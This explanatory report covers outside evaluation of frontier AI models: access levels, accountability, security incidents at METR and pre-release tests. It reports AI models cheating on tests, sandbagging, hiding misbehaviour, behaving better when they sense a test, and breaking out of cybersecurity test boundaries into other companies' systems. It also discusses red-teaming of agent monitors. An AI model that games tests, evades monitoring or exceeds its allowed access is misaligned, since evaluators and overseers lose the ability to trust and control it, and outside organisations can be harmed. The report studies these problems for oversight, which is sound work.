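# Outside experts in frontier AI safety research: access, knowledge sharing and accountability

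## Who are the outside experts, and what do AI companies ask of them?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, some have let outside experts test their models. Outside experts now also review the companies' written arguments about risk, and since 2026 a few have worked inside the companies' offices. These experts come from government institutes, non-profits, consultancies, universities and think tanks, and occasionally from a competitor.

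Outside experts have a role because AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. A developer holds the model, its own test results and records of what the model has done inside the company. Customers, insurers, legislators and everyone else exposed to the risk see what the developer publishes. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reported on the speed of Anthropic's work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the report mattered because details about the technology and its risks had come mainly from the companies.

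More publishing would close only part of this gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that some details should stay confidential, since fully describing a model's safeguards would help people break them, and that many details mean little without expert interpretation. They expect public information to become less useful with time, partly because a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for its own use. They also think internal checks are not enough, because colleagues share blind spots and the managers who want to ship a model also decide whether it is too risky to ship. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do outside checking, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But Anthropic, a developer, gives much the same account in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to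 its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

### The basic terms

Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends them. This includes OpenAI, but not a firm that just uses OpenAI's model on its customer-service page. An *external evaluator*, such as METR, is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

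During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, called *checkpoints*. In response to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. Testing a model before it reaches customers or the public is called *pre-deployment evaluation*. OpenAI reported some of the findings in o3's *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

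But risk can begin well before release, during *internal deployment*, when a developer uses its own models in its own work, for example to write the company's code. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe dangers arise at this stage, such as a misaligned model trying to corrupt its successor.

What evaluators can learn depends on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, they see only its outputs, like any paying user. *White-box access* lets them examine all of the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it acquires in training), and *grey-box access* lets them examine some of them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this *chain of thought* from users, but several outside organisations could read GPT-5's, according to OpenAI's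 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One purpose was to catch *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A tester who sees only the model's answers could mistake sandbagging for a lack of ability.

*Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In an exercise that METR published in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

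Two kinds of company document come up often. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has a "High" level for biological and cyber capability. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

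In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Companies also use "embedded" for narrower arrangements. *Redaction* means removing information from a report before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" about METR's November report, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

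An *audit* is stricter than any of this. An independent party uses non-public evidence to verify a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, much as an accountant checks a firm's books against accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, though they counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report as a first instance at their lowest level of assurance.

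Finally, a *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. For example, a researcher who tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and then reported the flaw would keep her account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) explains that people have called for a safe harbour because researchers who probe models now risk losing access or facing legal threats.

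### The kinds of outsider

| Kind | Examples | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Public standing, and in some collaborations deeper access than most outsiders get |
| Research organisations, mostly non-profit | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research, SecureBio | Test methods of their own and a specialism |
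| Commercial firms | Faculty (part of the consultancy Accenture), Irregular, Goodfire | Paid specialist services, such as adversarial testing or analysis of a model's internals |
| Academics | Researchers at Stanford, Cambridge and MIT | Work on whether the tests measure anything |
| Think tanks | GovAI; AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Proposed standards and rules for the whole field |
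| Rival developers | OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025 | Staff who build comparable systems themselves |

Brundage and colleagues credit the two government institutes' pre-deployment tests with finding safety issues that developers then fixed before release. They doubt that governments could do all of this work themselves, because most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the speed of the industry. They would prefer private auditors under public supervision.

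The research organisations specialise in different risks. METR first studied whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, then moved on to autonomous work in general. Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered all three. Redwood concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio on biological risks. Transluce studies model behaviour such as manipulation and builds tools that help others study it.

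Academics often point out weaknesses in the tests. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that the results get less accurate as systems grow more complex. Rival companies have daily experience of building such models, which no university has. After Anthropic's 2025 exchange with OpenAI, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore all the productive ideas for test scenarios.

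The pool of outside experts is small. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* cites field scans that found that auditors lacked adequate shared standards, tools and legal protection, and were concentrated in well-resourced places, with people from the Global South consistently underrepresented. The companies also choose which evaluators get access.

### From GPT-4 to a desk in the office

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for dangerous abilities, TIME reported in March 2024. Her group, METR, says it published an update on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. It was called ARC Evals until that December. The early tests checked whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself. Governments supported safety testing. The Bletchley Declaration, which 29 countries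 signed in November 2023, assigned developers of the most powerful systems a responsibility for it. The testers were more cautious, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready." For some time afterwards, outside testing often meant examining the final checkpoint shortly before launch.

From late 2025, outside experts began to examine AI companies as well as their models. METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated. Apollo Research pointed out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which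 arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators into their companies, and on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. METR's team had started at Anthropic by mid-October. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought these agreements fell far short of OpenAI's promise.

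### What the companies ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, sorts outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work on the developer's terms. An assessor may rerun a test, which is most useful when a result is just below a danger threshold. Another option is to review the method, for example by asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The assessor may also review the whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Models give varying answers, so exact replication may be impossible. A review of methods misses mistakes in how the developer ran the test. A review of the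 whole argument relies on documents that describe the safeguards as designed, which may not match how they work in practice.

When the aim is robustness, outsiders use their own methods. In open-ended assessment, they decide what to test and how; the Forum names METR and Apollo as examples. In adversarial testing, they attack the safeguards as a criminal would, perhaps by persisting over many turns of conversation. If several groups reach the same conclusion by different methods, it deserves more confidence. But the results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and the worst attack may be found only after release, when far more people are trying.

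Supplementation is a loan of expertise. A biosecurity specialist helps the developer to design a test that its own staff could not have designed.

OpenAI describes three kinds of collaboration with outside experts. The first is independent evaluation, in which outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. The second is methodology review, which is for cases where outsiders could not practically run the test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did the retraining itself, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment, and spent several weeks showing outside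 assessors its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The third is probing by subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

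The two schemes line up fairly well:

- Independent evaluation is the Forum's open-ended assessment, so it belongs under robustness.
- Methodology review belongs under confirmation, where the Forum uses the same name for it.
- Expert probing is mostly supplementation, although OpenAI adds that the experts also stress-tested its claims about novices.

The Forum's and OpenAI's categories don't fully match. The Forum counts adversarial testing as a form of robustness assessment, while OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity. OpenAI's list has no heading for rerunning its tests or for judging its whole safety argument, which is roughly what METR did with Anthropic's February report. That review also shows that a reviewer may decline to confirm, so "confirmation" is an optimistic name for the work.

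These differences matter to anyone who reads "third-party assessment" in a system card, because the phrase can refer either to a team that chose its own tests and could have embarrassed the developer or to a biologist who filled in the developer's survey. The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. Both kinds of work are useful, but only a team that chooses its own tests is much of a check on the company.

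### Knowledge sharing and accountability

People defend outside assessment on two grounds that are easily confused. The first is *knowledge sharing*, which means that outsiders and the public learn something true that they would not otherwise have known. The second is *accountability*, which means that someone can judge the company against a standard and the company faces consequences if it falls short.

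An arrangement can share knowledge well but provide little accountability. In November 2026, METR publicly reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That is useful knowledge, subject to the caveat about redactions. But there is no agreed standard for how fast is too fast, and METR has no power to slow anyone down. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, a standard that Anthropic itself wrote.

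An outside assessment can also hold a company's management accountable without informing the public. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the committee acted on a bad finding about such a model, OpenAI's management would have answered to the committee, but the public might never hear about the finding or the response. Transluce writes that assessments of this kind cannot replace other forms of public accountability.

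Outside experts also share knowledge in ways that have little to do with the public. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to spread good practice among them. Experts who probe a model mainly inform its developer. Both kinds of sharing may make models safer without giving anyone outside a company a basis for judging it.

Nobody can judge a company on evidence they have not seen, but accountability also needs rules and someone with the power to enforce them, and the evaluators have little of either. Those who spoke to NPR said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must include. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The most serious consequence OpenAI had faced by November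 2026 came from outside the evaluation system, when California sued the company that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

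## How much can an outside evaluator see, and what does each level of access leave hidden?

A developer can truthfully write in a system card that outsiders tested its model, whether they had four days with a chat interface or two months with the model's weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a vocabulary for distinguishing these cases.

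They split access into three dimensions. *Model access* covers what evaluators can do with the model, from sending it prompts to reading and altering its internals. *Model information* covers what the developer tells them about training data, deployment plans, internal test results and safeguards. The third dimension is *time*. More of one only partly makes up for less of another. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset but only black-box access will still struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), and extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator with only three days to read it.

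Three Access Levels combine these dimensions. Each includes everything in the level below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: prompts and outputs, with checkpoints, versions without safety training, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, token probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves |
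| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own tests; its safeguards and their performance | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Adds dataset contents, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

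Filters are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples the evaluator chooses. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text, and gradients measure how its output would respond to small changes inside it. Level 1 gives more access than the name "black box" suggests, because it includes a model without safety training, which no ordinary customer gets.

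Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to Levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, with Level 1 as the minimum. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied only on what companies had made public. Level 2 also combines kinds of access given in separate cases. For instance, OpenAI had once allowed fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had shown the British and American government institutes some of their filters' scores and design. For Level 3, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

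### What each level can test

Level 1 is good for refuting claims of inability. If a developer claims that its model cannot plan a network intrusion, one competent plan disproves the claim. But the evaluators need the right version of the model. Anthropic says that in some cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, its models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training. Such a model may refuse a task, which leaves evaluators unable to tell whether it could have done it. A "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, removes this obstacle. The raw chain of thought also helps, because it may show that a model held back.

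Access to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, lets evaluators see how its behavior changed. If a model lied often halfway through training and rarely at the end, evaluators who saw only the final version would not learn about the earlier lying. Those with checkpoints could detect the change, but they would still have to work out whether training had removed the lying or taught the model to hide it.

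Evaluators with Level 1 access cannot establish that a model has no backdoor, because they cannot try every prompt and the trigger may be a phrase no one would think to type.

Level 2 lets evaluators fine-tune a model to test whether it would stay harmless even if a determined customer retrained it. Fine-tuning also gives a more reliable upper limit on ability. If a model fails a hacking test but passes after brief training on a few similar problems, it probably had most of the skill already. The evaluator has to keep the training light, because enough of it would teach the skill from scratch. A Level 2 evaluator still can't verify that a model behaved well for the right reason, because the model may have recognised the test and written nothing about it.

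Level 3 lets evaluators investigate that claim, because they can search the activations for signs of recognition. But even full access to a model does not include access to the company's internal systems. METR (2026) ran into this limit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tests and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed such incidents internally and reported them. If OpenAI detects less misbehaviour in a later model, however, that model may be safer or merely better at evading monitoring, and METR wrote that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which. Telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

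### What companies have granted

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published in April 2025, shows how little information evaluators sometimes had. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) quotes METR's caution that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance) and that it had "limited access to information about the model" that mattered for interpreting the results. The Decoder reported that METR no longer thought conventional test set-ups adequate for detecting risks such as sandbagging. Uuk, who handles European policy for the Future of Life Institute, concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

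The Future of Life Institute has compared what developers gave outside evaluators for a set of 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model without filters; early checkpoints | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
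| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model without filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model without filters | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No external testing mentioned | None mentioned |

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both that period and OpenAI's three weeks are well short of the 20 business days in Level 1. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators mostly find obvious problems in periods that short, because they have no time to build new tests or rerun the ones that failed. xAI's figure would exceed any the group had found on the public record, but the claim is hard to check because xAI did not name the evaluators.

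Besides wanting to release quickly, developers have another reason to keep testing windows short. A model may change a good deal in its last month of development, so an evaluator who starts early may test something quite different from what customers get. Giving evaluators early checkpoints and then the launch candidate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, is a sensible compromise if they have time to repeat the important tests.

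By June 2026, METR had much more to work with than it had for o3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR tested the model only through an API (a connection that lets outsiders run a model on the developer's computers). Its list of what it received includes no fine-tuning, token probabilities or activations, so its model access was still roughly Level 1.

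Evaluators' view of how companies use their models has expanded faster than their view into the models themselves. In February and March 2026, METR ran a month-long assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Even Meta took part, though the 2025 comparison lists no external testing for it. METR's *Updates* also lists a three-week exercise, published that March, in which a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

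### What a clean result is worth

Most of this testing consists of running a model many times and counting what it does. Suppose evaluators give a model 300 chances to sabotage a piece of code, and it never does. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

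With 300 runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the company then gives the model a million internal tasks, a test that found no sabotage is compatible with as many as 10,000 acts of it. The true number may well be zero, but 300 runs are too few to distinguish zero from 10,000.

| Runs without an instance | 95% upper bound on the rate | Instances this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
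| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Every tenfold improvement requires ten times as many runs. That is feasible for a quiz question, but hardly for a task that takes an agent hours, especially when the developer limits how fast evaluators may query the model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs also have to be independent and resemble the real work. An evaluator who runs each of ten scenarios thirty times has 300 runs, but learns little about an eleventh scenario.

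With Level 2 access, an evaluator can read the probability a model assigns to every possible next token, or fragment of text. These probabilities may show that the model would open its answer with "Yes" once in 100,000 attempts, so the evaluator doesn't have to run it until that happens. This works best for short answers. Sabotage may take hundreds of steps, and no single token's probability describes it.

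This arithmetic doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of real tasks but recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them. Three million clean runs would put the bound on its sabotage rate at one in a million, but it would still sabotage about 20,000 of every million real tasks. The runs measure only how the model behaves in tests, so adding more makes the evaluators more confident in a false conclusion.

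Even if the model recognises only some of the tests, the results become weaker evidence. If it recognises nine in ten, only about 30 of the 300 runs show how it behaves when it believes a task is real. The upper bound on the rate of the behaviour being tested for is then roughly 3/30, or 10%, so a million tasks could contain up to 100,000 instances.

### The case for looking inside the model

Some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes an experiment on o3 that Apollo ran with OpenAI. Researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then acted covertly. When they deleted its speculation about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so the first figure was too low by almost half. In a separate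 comparison, they inserted such speculation and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for the written kind. A second technique, which translates activations into words, found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing of the sort. These methods are new, and nobody can check their results against what a model has privately registered, so the percentages may be well off. Anthropic has firmer evidence that the internal patterns associated with test awareness affect behaviour. When it tried to suppress them in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

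Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and always affects results. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from a handful of models. Its demands for access are easier to defend. At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff needed some other form of access to reach their conclusions, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would itself benefit from this rule, but if Anthropic had to suppress test awareness before it could trust its own results, an outsider who can't do the same can't confirm them.

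Part of this case justifies only something less than white-box access. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit a model's reasoning, which a developer could offer without revealing the weights. For steering, the developer could similarly run a version of the model with test awareness already suppressed. Searching the activations for something the developer hasn't looked for is harder to arrange without giving the evaluator direct access.

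### What a thief could take

Developers' main objection to outside access is security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped the dangers with the help of 39 experts in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They want developers to match precautions to specific threats instead of restricting everyone. Google provided financial support for the work.

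The most obvious threat is theft of the weights, which would give the thief a working copy of the model. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone could send the model huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Details of the training data and methods could help a competitor build a similar model. An intruder who can alter the model could also plant a backdoor or remove its safety training, which would affect every later user of that copy. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. They include fine-tuning in this category, although Charnock and colleagues think developers could safely offer it today with the right safeguards.

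The two teams also use the same level numbers differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in Level 1, while Hurel and colleagues put it in Level 2. A company's offer of "Level 1 access" therefore may or may not include the raw chain of thought.

Hurel and colleagues describe one leak that began with outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of their other examples don't involve evaluators, and they acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical.

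On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An intruder found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets software use a model) and got it. Over three weeks, the intruder used up credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many credits and because nobody was paying a bill.

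The second case came closer to sensitive material. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been there. METR took the tool down after a tip-off about the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. The hackers had briefly interacted with the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen private data.

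METR called both incidents near-misses. The account is METR's own, though an outside consultancy, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft. METR's internal barriers probably limited the damage. METR (2026) had described in February how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what, and the researcher whose server leaked had no sensitive access. Neither incident involved white-box access. Black-box access is already worth stealing, and an evaluator that held activations or training details would have more to lose from a similar mistake.

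Models can cause problems during outside testing even if no one steals them. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do. Anthropic had stopped all its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and later notified three affected organisations and its testing partner, Irregular.

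Hurel and colleagues propose several controls that would have helped METR, including credentials that expire automatically, least-privilege access and a security check on evaluators before they get access. For white-box work, they suggest sealed computing environments from which nobody can export the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that an API can support some grey-box and white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and that evaluators could do the most sensitive work on site.

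Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions logged and reviewed, and their query patterns checked for signs of copying. This would make the tests less independent, because a developer that can read the tests can train its next model to pass them. For that reason, signatories to the EU Code may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai as keeping none. Draft EU rules that Uuk supports would also let the European Commission make a company switch off any logging that could track official tests. Spending alerts, which METR added to its keys where it could after the March theft, avoid part of this conflict because they track how much someone uses a model, not what they ask it.

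## What do outsiders test before a model is released, and what comes of it?

Outsiders usually get a new model in the last few weeks before its release, when it is almost finished. For most models, they need the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test those without permission because anyone can download them, but only after their release.

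### From agreement to system card

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR (2026) tested what the model could do for AI research and development, under an unpaid agreement. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. If a company's models help to build their successors, those successors may gain dangerous abilities faster than the company's safety staff or outsiders can prepare for them.

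METR did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment, which is roughly whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended.

Anthropic then gave METR API access for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another task tested Anthropic's model on a collection of rated conceptual arguments. A computer can time a training run, but much of a researcher's work is deciding which ideas are worth one, and the task with arguments comes closer to testing that.

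In June, OpenAI's package for GPT-5.6 Sol included a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software. A model can only run programs or edit files through such software, and a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI also sent METR some of its own benchmark scores, which proved very important.

After the testing, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic to review and edit, then approved the final text, which went into the Opus 5.5 system card. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary on Sol, though METR says their review did not change the summary's conclusions or tone.

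Few readers reach the evaluator's own summary, because a system card is long and its opening pages condense everything. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as evaluators that tested the model before release. A hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had confirmed Anthropic's position on the threshold. "Consistent with" is accurate but much weaker than "confirmed," and METR expressly said it was not trying to confirm that position.

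METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's work gave better evidence on the second question. The report came from an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and estimated the pace at 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra 0.9, AI alone had raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. The upper figure is just short of a doubling, but the top of the confidence interval is well above it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed her "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

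The September summary may still have been right, since the longer investigation covered unreleased models and continued into October. But evaluators who spend ten days setting tasks for a model can learn only what that model can do. How fast a company is moving depends on what its staff do with all their models, which evaluators can't observe through an API.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

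Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

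How much could this change the score? METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in hours, and log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2 to the power a/b.

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks, which makes a about 2.2. Of its ten runs on 16-hour tasks, four succeed without cheating, three fail and three involve cheating. The success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. The corresponding values of b are about 0.65, 0.48 and 0.34. Counting the three cheating runs as successes instead of failures therefore raises the horizon from about 10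 hours to about 90.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | About 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | About 90 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The jump is so large because the curve has to extend beyond the tasks tested. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies at a greater task length, where there is no data, and a slightly flatter curve puts that point at a much greater length.

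None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting every cheat as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

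METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test could not establish it, and METR relied partly on evidence from the company it was examining.

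Readers benefited from seeing all three numbers. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer could give regulators the lower figure and customers the higher one without inventing either. Because METR published both and explained the gap, readers could see that the test had stopped working for this model. They also learned how often the model cheats, which matters to anyone planning to give it unsupervised work.

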